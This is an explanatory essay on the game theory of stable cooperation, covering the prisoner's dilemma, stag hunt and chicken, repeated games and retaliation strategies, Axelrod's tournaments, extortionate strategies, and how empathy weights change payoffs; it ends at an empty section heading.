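# Conditions for stable cooperation: empathy, retaliation and gains from trade

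## Games, payoffs and equilibrium: the background

Cooperation is stable when nobody taking part would gain by cheating, by walking away, or by seizing what the others now hand over voluntarily. In the simplest case, two farmers on neighbouring land can trade, raid each other's barns, or leave each other alone. Their trade is easy to explain if a policeman punishes every raid, but it is harder to say when they would keep the peace without one. States face the same problem, since no court can compel them.

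Economists, political scientists and biologists study such cases with game theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) defines as the study of interdependent choice and action. A "game" is any situation in which a player's result depends on what others do as well as on the player's own choice. The theorist lists the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff in each outcome. These payoffs, called utilities, are numbers that rank outcomes by how much the player wants them, for whatever reason. A farmer who is fond of his neighbour puts a higher number on outcomes that are good for the neighbour. Players therefore need not be selfish, though they are in most textbook examples.

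A best reply is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other players do. An action is dominant if it is a best reply to everything the others might do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best reply to the rest, so no player gains by changing only his own. The outcome need not be good for any of them.

### The prisoner's dilemma

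Suppose each farmer can either cooperate, which means delivering the goods he promised and leaving the other's barn alone, or defect, which means keeping his goods and stealing from the other's barn. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have conventional letters: T = 5 for defecting alone (the temptation), R = 3 for mutual cooperation (the reward), P = 1 for mutual defection (the punishment) and S = 0 for cooperating alone (the sucker's payoff). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

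If the neighbour cooperates, a farmer gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the neighbour defects, the farmer gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is dominant because it gives the farmer more in either case. Both farmers therefore defect and get 1 each, when both could have had 3. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, because either player would gain 2 by switching from mutual cooperation, and a lone cooperator would gain 1 by switching to defection.

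As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, the argument requires each player to know only his own payoffs. He does not need to judge whether the other is rational or trustworthy. Reassurance therefore does not help, because a farmer who is certain that his neighbour will cooperate still does better by robbing him. Only the order of the four payoffs matters here, and nobody has to compare one farmer's 3 with the other's.

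Ordinary exchange has this form. The encyclopedia's example is Bill, who has a blue cap and wants a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap and wants a blue one. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, a swap gives both 3 and no swap leaves both with 1. Someone who keeps their own cap and also receives the other has 4. Keeping one's cap is the dominant strategy, and any market has to overcome or avoid this problem.

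Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher are usually credited with discovering the game. They worked on military strategy at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and in early 1950 they had two colleagues play a game of this kind 100 times in a row. The colleagues did not always defect. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, commented that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single round. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the familiar story in which a prosecutor offers each of two arrested robbers his freedom for testifying against the other.

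### Threats and promises over time

The dilemma remains when the players move in turn, even though the second can then reward the first. David Hume gave an example in the eighteenth century. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow, and both would gain if each helped with the other's harvest. But once the first farmer has had his neighbour's help, he has no reason to return it. The neighbour foresees this and does not help, so both lose their harvests. This reasoning starts with what the last mover will do and uses that to work out what the earlier mover will do.

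Backward reasoning also exposes empty threats, which a Nash equilibrium can depend on. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, gives the example of a chain store that wants to keep a rival out of a market. Suppose the store's strategy is to fight any entrant with a price war, and the rival's strategy is to stay out. This is a Nash equilibrium, because the rival does not want a price war and the store never has to start one. But if the rival did enter, the store would do better to share the market than to fight, so its threat is empty.

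A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules such cases out by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. A subgame is whatever remains of the game from some point onwards. Farmers without a policeman have to punish wrongdoers themselves, so it matters whether a farmer would still want to retaliate after being wronged.

Real agents may not meet the stricter standard of subgame perfection. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, notes that economists have long had examples in which evolutionary processes settle on Nash equilibria that are not subgame perfect. An empty threat that nobody tests does no harm to the player who makes it, so there is little pressure to drop it. Subgame perfection is therefore more useful as a test of whether a player would have reason to carry out a threat if challenged than as a guide to what people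 do.

### The assurance game and chicken

Cooperation can fail in games other than the prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt after a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each alone. In *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, Skyrms (2004) gives each hunter a payoff of 4 for sharing a stag, 3 for hunting hare, and 0 for hunting stag alone.

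| | Stag (cooperate) | Hare (defect) |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag (cooperate)** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare (defect)** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The crucial difference is that R now exceeds T, so nobody wants to cheat a partner who is cooperating. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. A hunter's best choice depends on what he expects the other to do, so trust matters here.

If a hunter has no idea what his partner will do and treats the two possibilities as equally likely, hunting stag gives him ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 on average, and hunting hare gives him 3. Hare is the better choice under complete uncertainty, so game theorists call it risk dominant. In general, defection is risk dominant when T + P is greater than R + S, and here the sums are 6 and 4. Unlike the dominance argument, this calculation depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order.

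With these numbers, a hunter needs to be at least 75 per cent sure of his partner before the stag is worth the risk. Cooperation is harder in larger groups. Suppose that the hunt needs everyone, the payoffs stay the same, and each hunter independently keeps his post nine times in ten. With two companions, the chance that both do so is 81 per cent, so the stag is still worth the risk. With three, the chance falls to 73 per cent, and a sensible hunter goes for the hare, even though everyone is fairly reliable and would prefer the stag. Hume likewise observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot.

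Chicken is the prisoner's dilemma with the two lowest payoffs swapped, so mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Two farmers who would ruin each other in a fight are in this position.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

The best reply to a defector is now to give way, since 1 is better than 0, while the best reply to a cooperator is still to defect. So there are two equilibria in which one side defects and the other gives way, and each side prefers the one in which it defects. In a third equilibrium, each side chooses at random, cooperating one time in three, so both defect and fight in four rounds out of nine. Biologists call this game Hawk-Dove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* traces the name to John Maynard Smith's work on how animals protect or acquire resources.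 An outsider who sees no fighting in a game of Chicken may be seeing two sides that cooperate, or one that has learnt to submit to the other.

### Possible, unique, reached

Someone who argues that rivals can live in peace may be making any of three claims, and writers slide between them.

The weakest condition is that cooperation is possible, meaning that some equilibrium includes it. In a symmetric game with two actions, this requires only that R be at least as large as T, so that cooperating with a partner who cooperates is no worse than cheating him.

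A stronger claim is that cooperation is the only equilibrium. This also requires S to exceed P, so that cooperating is better than defecting when the other player defects. In the farmers' dilemma, a policeman can achieve this by fining every defector 3. The fine lowers T from 5 to 2 and P from 1 to −2, which makes cooperation dominant, so neither farmer needs to trust the other. A fine of 1.5 is too small, because it lowers P to −0.5, below S, but leaves T at 3.5, still above R, which turns the game into chicken.

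Without an outside enforcer, cooperation is usually only one of several possible equilibria. Skyrms shows that if two players expect to meet often enough, repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. He notes that this changes the problem of cooperation without solving it, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Rasmusen writes that in games with no known end, permanent cooperation can be an equilibrium, but so can practically anything else.

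The last claim is that the agents will actually reach the equilibrium. Listing the equilibria cannot establish this. Skyrms describes experiments in which people play the stag hunt repeatedly with changing partners. Some groups end up all hunting stag and others all hunting hare, depending on how many people started with each. He also considers large populations that move towards strategies with above-average payoffs, apart from rare random departures. With his payoffs, such a population spends almost all its time hunting hare, because it takes far fewer random departures to end stag hunting than to establish it.

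Agents can also depart from equilibrium by cooperating more than it predicts. Binmore reports that somewhat more than half of people cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma in the laboratory, although defection is the dominant strategy. He thinks Nash equilibrium usually predicts rather well when the problem is simple, the rewards are adequate and the players have had time to learn by trial and error, and that it sometimes does so under looser conditions. He adds that nobody expects beginners to play the equilibrium.

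Players sometimes leave a possible outcome out of the payoff table. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. W. G. Nicholson, who wrote it, compared the cases in which only Britain builds, only Russia builds, and both build. He concluded that Britain should build, but he left out the case in which neither does. Without that case, we cannot tell whether the two empires were in a prisoner's dilemma or merely needed assurance, because that depends on whether each preferred building alone (T) to neither building (R).

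### Ways out of the dilemma

If the farmers' payoffs start at 5, 3, 1 and 0, those payoffs have to change before the farmers can have peace without a policeman. There are three main candidates for changing them, and each mainly affects a different payoff.

The players may have other preferences. If a farmer cares about his neighbour, being cheated is no longer a pure loss, because he values the neighbour's gain, so S rises above 0. R rises too, because each farmer also values the other's share. Defection may also have later consequences. A raid that brings reprisals next season is worth less than 5 today, so T falls. Finally, a partner may be worth more alive and free than robbed, enslaved or dead. When trade produces much more than a raider could carry off or extort, R rises, and it exceeds T if the surplus is large enough.

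Jervis gives a fuller list for states. He argues that cooperation becomes more likely with larger gains from mutual cooperation, smaller losses from being exploited, smaller gains from exploiting others, larger costs of mutual defection, and more confidence that the other side will cooperate. Confidence does not change the payoffs. It can be enough for cooperation in an assurance game, but it makes no difference in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Making war more terrible lowers P, but that alone does not make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. If P falls from 1 to −1 in the farmers' table, T is still above R, and the game becomes chicken, in which each side tries to make the other give way. A low P helps more when the game is repeated, because a player who cheats can then expect mutual defection in later rounds.

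### What different kinds of evidence can settle

We can use game theory to work out which outcomes are equilibria for given payoffs, but not to find out what payoffs real agents have. When a game has several equilibria, the theory often does not determine which one the agents will reach.

Experimenters can set the monetary payoffs and watch what people choose, but the stakes are usually small and people bring habits with them. Binmore explains the frequent cooperation in first rounds by arguing that the laboratory game triggers norms people learnt in everyday life, where they meet the same partners again and cheats can expect punishment. If he is right, a single experimental round partly measures the repeated games subjects play outside the laboratory.

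Historical cases involve stakes that experiments lack, such as conquest and enslavement, but nobody recorded the payoffs. Skyrms concedes that although early humans plainly hunted cooperatively, it is not easy to infer what a share of the kill was worth or whether hunting alone was the risk-dominant choice.

Tests of AI systems address the narrower question of whether these systems play the games as people do. Evidence about people cannot settle this, because an AI system may lack the affection or fear of reprisal that may keep human neighbours at peace.

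## Theory: how the threat of retaliation sustains cooperation

Two farmers who will deal with each other again next season can retaliate if one raids the other. Whether this threat prevents raids depends on how much next season matters to them. The discount factor, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next round relative to this one. Impatience and any chance that the dealings will end both lower δ. A farmer who values next season's income at 95 per cent of this season's, and who sees a 10 per cent chance that the dealings will end, has a δ of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. If players are fully patient, so that δ reflects only the chance of an ending, they can expect 1/(1 − δ) rounds in all, which is two rounds at δ = 0.5 and ten at δ = 0.9.

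### Grim trigger

The harshest simple form of retaliation is grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. Against a neighbour who follows this rule, a farmer who keeps cooperating gets R in every round, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ). If he defects now, he gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

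R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4 = 1/2. If the farmer raids, he gains 2 this season and loses 2 in every later season.

*Repeated Games*, an online textbook chapter, applies the same numbers to two building firms bidding for city contracts. At δ = 1/4 each firm undercuts the other, and at δ = 3/4 both can keep their bids high. The firms' cooperation consists of overcharging the city, so the theory covers conspiracies as well as friendships, and outsiders may prefer that such cooperation fail.

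Grim trigger is subgame perfect. Once somebody has defected, each farmer expects the other to defect forever, and the best reply to that is to defect too, so each has reason to carry out the threat. But subgame perfection does not rule out renegotiation. Both farmers lose 2 a season while the punishment lasts, so both would gain by agreeing to forget the raid. If they expect to reach such an agreement, the threat will not deter either of them from raiding.

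The threshold also explains why partners desert someone who is failing. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, describes how manufacturers close to bankruptcy find that even their best customers refuse to pay, claiming that the goods are defective. The customers' temptation has not changed, but they no longer expect to need this supplier next year.

### Tit for tat

Under grim trigger, a single defection ends cooperation permanently. Tit for tat is milder. A player using it cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. Someone who has cheated can restore cooperation by cooperating once while the other player retaliates.

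That leniency creates a new temptation to defect in one round, cooperate during the retaliation in the next, and then defect again. Each pair of rounds yields T + δS, compared with R + δR from steady cooperation. Steady cooperation is at least as good when δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 with the farmers' payoffs. Permanent defection brings the same payoffs against tit for tat as against grim trigger, so cooperation is at least as good as permanent defection when δ ≥ 1/2. Axelrod proves that if neither alternating nor permanent defection beats cooperation against tit for tat, no other strategy does.

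Tit for tat is a Nash equilibrium at any δ from 2/3 upwards, but its threats fail the stricter test. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and a neighbour has just defected once. If the victim retaliates and both then go on copying each other, they take turns robbing each other, and the victim gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 26.3. If he overlooks the offence, he gets 3 in every round, worth 30. He therefore does better not to retaliate, as he would at any δ above 2/3. Below 2/3 he would retaliate, but there the neighbour would gain by raiding in the first place. At exactly 2/3 the strategy fails the test after a round in which both defected, because either player would gain by cooperating once. Rasmusen's chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* (2006) makes the same point about players who do not discount the future.

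### When cooperation is worth the risk

Even when δ is above 1/2, a farmer still has to guess which equilibrium his neighbour expects. Suppose each farmer chooses once between grim trigger and permanent defection. At δ = 0.9, their discounted average payoffs per round are as follows.

| | Grim trigger | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 3, 3 | 0.9, 1.4 |
| **Always defect** | 1.4, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

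This is an assurance game. For any δ, the entries 0.9 and 1.4 become δ and 5 − 4δ. Grim trigger is risk dominant when 3 + δ is at least (5 − 4δ) + 1, which means δ ≥ 0.6. The general formula in *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) uses different notation but gives the same threshold.

When δ is between 0.5 and 0.6, then, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a cautious farmer would avoid it. At δ = 0.55 he needs to be about 69 per cent sure that his neighbour will play grim trigger, while at δ = 0.9 he needs to be only 6 per cent sure. The sucker's payoff S affects the risk of cooperating, but it does not appear in the grim-trigger condition because a player who expects cooperation never expects to receive it. As *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) points out, a larger loss from cooperating alone raises the threshold for risk dominance but not the threshold for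 equilibrium. If S fell from 0 to −4, cooperation would still be possible at 0.5 but would not be risk dominant until 0.78.

Long horizons also help cooperation to get started. Axelrod imagines a few players of tit for tat among many players who always defect, with δ at 0.9. Two defectors who meet get a total of 10 each. A player of tit for tat gets 9 against a defector, having lost the first round, but 30 against another player of tit for tat. He outscores the defectors if as few as about 5 per cent of his dealings are with other players of tit for tat. But a cluster of defectors cannot profit among players of tit for tat if a lone defector cannot.

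### Hidden cheating and unequal power

So far every raid has been visible, and each farmer has been able to hurt the other equally. Suppose instead that the victim notices a defection only with probability q, though he never mistakes cooperation for defection. Cheating once gains T − R today. With probability q it costs R − P in every later round, a loss worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Both differences are 2 in the farmers' case, so grim trigger deters cheating when

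2 ≤ q × 2δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

If the victim notices only one raid in four, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Better detection can therefore make up for less patience. Under grim trigger, a false alarm also ends an honest partnership. If there is a one per cent chance in each round that either farmer wrongly suspects the other, the partnership lasts a hundred rounds on average.

Unequal power affects cooperation by changing the fallback payoff, which is what a player can still secure when the other retaliates as harshly as possible. Suppose the stronger farmer has high walls and a full barn, so the weaker farmer's retaliation can reduce his payoff only to 2.5. Replacing P with 2.5 gives him a threshold of (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.8. The weaker farmer has more to lose from retaliation, so his threshold is still 0.5, but peace requires both to hold back. If the weaker farmer cannot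 reduce the stronger farmer's payoff below 3, retaliation leaves the stronger farmer no worse off than cooperation would, and no δ under 1 is enough to sustain peace.

The two difficulties compound each other. The table gives the δ that the stronger farmer needs.

| Stronger farmer's fallback | Every raid noticed | One in two noticed | One in four noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
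| 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 3 | none | none | none |

The weaker farmer can make cooperation possible again by giving up part of his share. If cooperation gives the stronger farmer 4 and the weaker one 2, the stronger farmer needs a δ of only (5 − 4)/(5 − 3) = 0.5, even with a fallback of 3. But the weaker farmer now gains more by cheating, so his own threshold rises to (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75.

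### The folk theorem

The terms of cooperation can leave a player with barely more than his fallback payoff. This follows from the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, sets out the version that Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986. For any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives every player more than his fallback payoff, some subgame-perfect equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game yields those averages if δ is close enough to 1.

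The theorem assumes that all players see what the others have done and can't foresee a last round. With three or more players, it also requires payoffs varied enough for the group to punish one member without hurting everyone else as much. How close δ must be to 1 depends on the payoffs.

Equal sharing and tribute both satisfy the theorem, and the same threat can sustain either. Suppose that the stronger farmer robs the weaker every second season, and that the weaker never resists. The weaker gets 3 and 0 in alternate seasons, an average of 1.5, while the stronger gets 3 and 5, an average of 4. Both understand that if either departs from this pattern, they will both defect for ever and get 1 each per season, so the weaker farmer does better by submitting. If δ is about 0.85 or more, neither farmer gains by departing from the arrangement.

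The theorem therefore gives little support to the prediction that repetition alone will produce fair cooperation. Rasmusen shows that any finite stretch of behaviour, including rounds in which a player gets less than his fallback, can occur in some equilibrium if the players are patient enough. He concludes that a theorist who favours one equilibrium must explain why the players would choose it over the many others.

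### A known last round

Players can retaliate only if they meet again, so a known end date undermines the threat. If the farmers know that they will deal with each other for exactly twenty seasons, neither can punish a raid in the twentieth, so both defect then. Nothing they do in the nineteenth season can change that, so they defect in the nineteenth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, mutual defection in every round is the only Nash equilibrium outcome, however many rounds there are.

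An uncertain end keeps cooperation from unraveling only if the end stays uncertain however long the game has lasted. Rasmusen compares a game of exactly eight rounds with one that ends by chance after eight rounds on average. After seven rounds, the first game has one round left, while the second, if still going, is still expected to last eight more. If the players know only that the game will end at some point before round 100, cooperation unravels backward from round 100.

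David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson gave the standard reply in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982). They dropped the assumption that each player is certain the other is a calculating egoist. Suppose a farmer sees one chance in twenty that his neighbour plays tit for tat, and fears that he will otherwise defect at once. If the farmer cooperates until the neighbour defects, he risks losing 1. But if the neighbour does play tit for tat, the farmer gets 3N over N rounds, whereas permanent defection would have given him N + 4. The gamble is worthwhile once N reaches 12. A calculating neighbour knows this, and so has reason to play tit for tat too until near the end. Kreps and his colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that does not grow with the length of the game, so most rounds of a long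 game are cooperative.

*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) derives cooperation from a different definition of equilibrium. Each player chooses only how reliably to follow grim trigger, and that reliability is the same at every point in the game. Full cooperation is then stable when (H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R), where H is the number of rounds, and the farmers need only three rounds. But such a player cannot cooperate faithfully and then defect in the last round, the move that starts the unravelling. The result applies to agents with fixed habits and does not refute the older argument.

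### Axelrod's tournaments

Since the theory allows so many equilibria, the political scientist Robert Axelrod tried to find out which strategies would do well against a variety of opponents. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself, and a program that chose at random. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted the simplest program, tit for tat, which won with an average of 504 points a game, compared with the 600 that unbroken mutual cooperation would have given.

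The top eight programs were the only ones that never defected first, except perhaps in the last few rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, and the best of the others averaged 401. Everyone knew that round 200 was the last, yet cooperation did not unravel. Grim trigger scored lowest of the eight. It is the strongest deterrent, but deterrence fails against programs that do not calculate what they will lose by defecting, and grim trigger then gives up any chance of further cooperation.

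A program called Joss shows the danger of small provocations. It played tit for tat, except that it had a one-in-ten chance of defecting after the other side had cooperated. When it played against tit for tat, its first unprovoked defection set off alternating reprisals. Its second led to permanent mutual defection, and the game ended 241 to 236.

Axelrod published these results and then held a second tournament, which received 62 entries from six countries. He replaced the fixed game length with a 0.346 per cent chance of ending after each move. Tit for tat won again. Tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament but came 24th in the second, because some entrants had written programs to exploit such leniency.

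In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code to run again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the reruns, and Otto Borufsen's entry, third in the original, won 31 per cent. The field suited tit for tat because many entrants knew that it had won before and wrote programs to cooperate with it. The average rate of cooperation was 75 per cent. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, most of the top performers were programs that computers had trained for the game, and these cooperated with each other while exploiting weaker opponents. Borufsen's was the best of the original entries, in 16th place. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands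 of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of tournament.

### Errors and forgiveness

Axelrod's programs never defected by accident. When two players of tit for tat make occasional errors, a single slip starts a chain of alternating reprisals that lasts until another error ends it or turns it into mutual defection. Over a long enough game they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes and average 2.25 points a round, hardly better than the 2 they would get by alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Rarer errors make each phase last longer but don't change the average. When Knight and colleagues reversed one move in a hundred at random, cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent and tit for tat lost its lead.

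Generous tit for tat repairs this by sometimes forgiving a defection, but forgiving too often makes defection profitable. A patient player who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2, and loses 3 in the next round if the other player retaliates. If the other player forgives with probability g, the expected loss is 3(1 − g), which exceeds the gain only if g is below 1/3. When Knight and colleagues added a small set of later strategies to Axelrod's field, generous tit for tat with a forgiveness probability of about 1/3 came third, one place above tit for tat.

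Win-stay, lose-shift is another remedy. Its player repeats his last move if it brought him T or R, and changes it if it brought P or S. After a mistaken defection, the victim switches to defection and the offender continues to defect. Both then get P, both switch, and cooperation resumes. Two such players need only two rounds to recover, but a permanent defector can exploit them because they cooperate with him every second round. The defector gets 5 and 1 in turn, which with any discounting is worth slightly more than a steady 3. With these payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift therefore cannot deter permanent defection at any value of δ. To do so, it needs a reward R above the average of T and P.

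### Extortion

Tit for tat never gets more than its opponent in a single match. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) introduced zero-determinant strategies, with which a player can enforce a fixed advantage. The player needs to remember only the last round, and cooperates with a probability that depends on what both players did in that round.

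Suppose that Ann cooperates with probability 8/9 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating alone, 1/3 after defecting alone, and 0 after mutual defection. Let a, b, c and d be the shares of rounds, over a long game with Bob, that end in each of those four ways. Ann cooperates in a share a + b of all rounds. Her rule also makes that share equal to (8/9)a + (1/2)b + (1/3)c. Setting the two equal and multiplying by 18 gives

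−2a − 9b + 6c = 0.

A player's surplus is their payoff minus 1, the payoff from mutual defection. Ann's surplus minus twice Bob's is −2 after mutual cooperation, −9 when she cooperates alone, 6 when she defects alone, and 0 after mutual defection. These are the coefficients in the equation, so the difference averages zero. Ann's average surplus is therefore twice Bob's, whatever he does.

Bob does best by always cooperating, which gives him 2.25 and Ann 3.5. If he always defects, both get 1. Press and Dyson show that an opponent who merely adjusts towards whatever raises his payoff will therefore give in to the extortion. But one who sees what Ann is doing can refuse, and then she loses 2.5 a round while he loses only 1.25. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) argues that players who anticipate extortion can force the other player to adopt a fairer strategy by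 refusing. The outcome then depends on who gives way first, as in the game of chicken.

Evolutionary theorists replied that extortion fails once it spreads. Two players with Ann's strategy soon fall into mutual defection and get 1 each, so such players do badly in a population where they often meet each other. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) shows that such strategies are not evolutionarily stable and give way to less coercive ones. In the simulations in *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013), evolving populations spent a disproportionate amount of time near generous strategies, whose players accept less than their opponents when cooperation falters.

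This reply depends on extortioners meeting each other. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion has much better prospects when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the organisms living inside it. A lord who plays this game only with peasants is in the same favourable position.

### Reputation and the cost of punishing

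A trader who will never see a customer again need not fear that customer's retaliation, but later customers may still punish him for cheating. If news of a fraud becomes general with probability q, and everyone who hears it refuses to cooperate with him from then on, the detection formula applies again, and he gains nothing by cheating when δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). Here δ is the chance that he goes on trading with anybody, which can be high even if he never meets the same person twice. Third parties can also make up for a victim's weakness. A victim who can reduce a strong cheat's payoff only to 2.5 may, with the help of every other customer, reduce it to 1, which lowers the threshold for δ from 0.8 back to 0.5.

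Victims sometimes retaliate to deter others who are watching. The chain store's threat of a price war is empty in a single market, but a store with branches in twenty towns might fight the first rival at a loss to frighten off rivals in the other nineteen. Rasmusen's chapter shows that this plan unravels backward from the last town, just as cooperation unravels from a known last round. The threat can work again if rivals have a small doubt about whether the store enjoys fighting, as a similar doubt restored cooperation in the work of Kreps and his colleagues. Maintaining such a reputation can involve heavy losses. Axelrod attributes the American escalation in Vietnam in 1965 mainly to the wish to deter challenges elsewhere.

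Punishment by third parties requires more information than retaliation by the victim. A neighbour who refuses to deal with a cheat has also failed to cooperate, so the record of his behaviour has to include his reason for refusing. Otherwise, others may take him for a cheat too.

Punishing a cheat also means giving up a gain. If a known cheat now offers to trade honestly, a neighbour who turns him away loses 2 that season, while the deterrent benefits all the neighbours equally, so each would rather leave the shunning to the others. In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof, players therefore also punish anyone who fails to punish. Rasmusen explains that simply making each penalty harsher than the last does not work when players discount the future, because the penalties cannot grow fast enough. Instead, each new lapse lengthens the punishment, and the heaviest share falls on whoever lapsed last.

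If δ is 0.9 and the others would treat a farmer who fails to punish as a cheat, he would lose 2 × 0.9/0.1 = 18 by not punishing, so he will pay up to 18 to punish. If he expects them to overlook his failure, he has no reason to pay, and if everyone expects this, nobody punishes. Two villages with the same payoffs and the same δ can therefore differ in whether people punish cheats.

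## Theory: how empathy and emotions change the game

Retaliation can deter a farmer who cares only about his own harvest from raiding his neighbour. If he also cares about the neighbour, he has another reason not to raid him, which would hold even if they never met again.

People use "empathy" to mean several things. Ann may feel with Bob, so that his hunger distresses her. She may be concerned for him, wanting him to do well and being willing to give something up for it. Or she may model his mind, working out what he knows and what he will do next. Only concern changes her payoffs. Distress often leads to concern, but Ann can also relieve it by looking away. Modelling helps her pursue the aims she already has. It can help both players in a stag hunt, where Ann needs to know whether Bob will turn up. But swindlers need the same skill, and so do extortioners, who profit only if their victims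 give in.

### Caring about the other's payoff

Let 5, 3, 1 and 0 now stand for the goods each farmer takes home, and let each farmer's utility be his own goods plus w times the other's. The empathy weight w is 0 for an egoist and 1 for someone who values the other's goods as highly as his own. A negative w represents spite. This calculation requires measuring both farmers' goods in the same unit, which the ordinary prisoner's dilemma does not require. If both have the same w, their utilities are as follows.

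| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 3w, 3 + 3w | 5w, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 5w | 1 + w, 1 + w |

If Bob cooperates, Ann does at least as well by cooperating when 3 + 3w ≥ 5, or w ≥ 2/3. If Bob defects, she does at least as well by cooperating when 5w ≥ 1 + w, or w ≥ 1/4. In general, the two thresholds are (T − R)/(R − S) and (P − S)/(T − P). They differ here because cooperating with a defector lowers Ann's payoff by 1 and raises Bob's by 4, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers hers by 2 and raises his by 3.

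Below w = 1/4, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation becomes dominant only from w = 2/3. Between these values, the farmers are playing chicken. At w = 1/2, counting empathy, each gets 4.5 from mutual cooperation, 5 from defecting alone, 2.5 from cooperating alone and 1.5 from mutual defection. In both equilibria without random play, one farmer defects and receives a material payoff of 5, while the other cooperates and receives nothing. The exploited farmer still cooperates because he values the other's gain at 2.5, which is more than the 1.5 he would get from mutual defection. Moderate empathy therefore prevents mutual defection here but leads to exploitation.

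The thresholds depend on the payoffs. When Bill and Rose swap caps, each gives up 1 to provide the other with 3, whatever the other does. Both thresholds are then 1/3, so no value of w makes the game chicken. If a lone cooperator in the farmers' game got −4 instead of 0, the threshold would be 2/7 against a cooperator and 5/4 against a defector, and any w between those values would produce an assurance game.

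### When one cares more than the other

The next table shows the goods Ann and Bob get from a single round when their weights differ. It lists Ann's first and leaves out random play.

| | Bob's w below 1/4 | Bob's w between 1/4 and 2/3 | Bob's w above 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann's w below 1/4** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| **Ann's w between 1/4 and 2/3** | 0, 5 | 5, 0 or 0, 5 | 5, 0 |
| **Ann's w above 2/3** | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

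If Bob is an egoist and Ann's weight rises from 0 to 1/2, his goods rise from 1 to 5 and hers fall from 1 to 0. Ann doesn't regret cooperating, since her utility is 2.5 and defecting would have given her 1.5. But in terms of goods alone, Bob has collected all the gains from her concern and some of her own harvest too. Bob doesn't have to be an egoist to do this. He still robs Ann if his weight is 0.6 and hers is 0.7.

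One-sided concern can do more good when the stronger side has it. A stronger farmer with a w of at least 2/3 will leave the weaker one alone even without fear of retaliation. We would need historical evidence to know whether concern ever restrained conquerors or slaveholders to that degree.

### Guilt, envy and fairness

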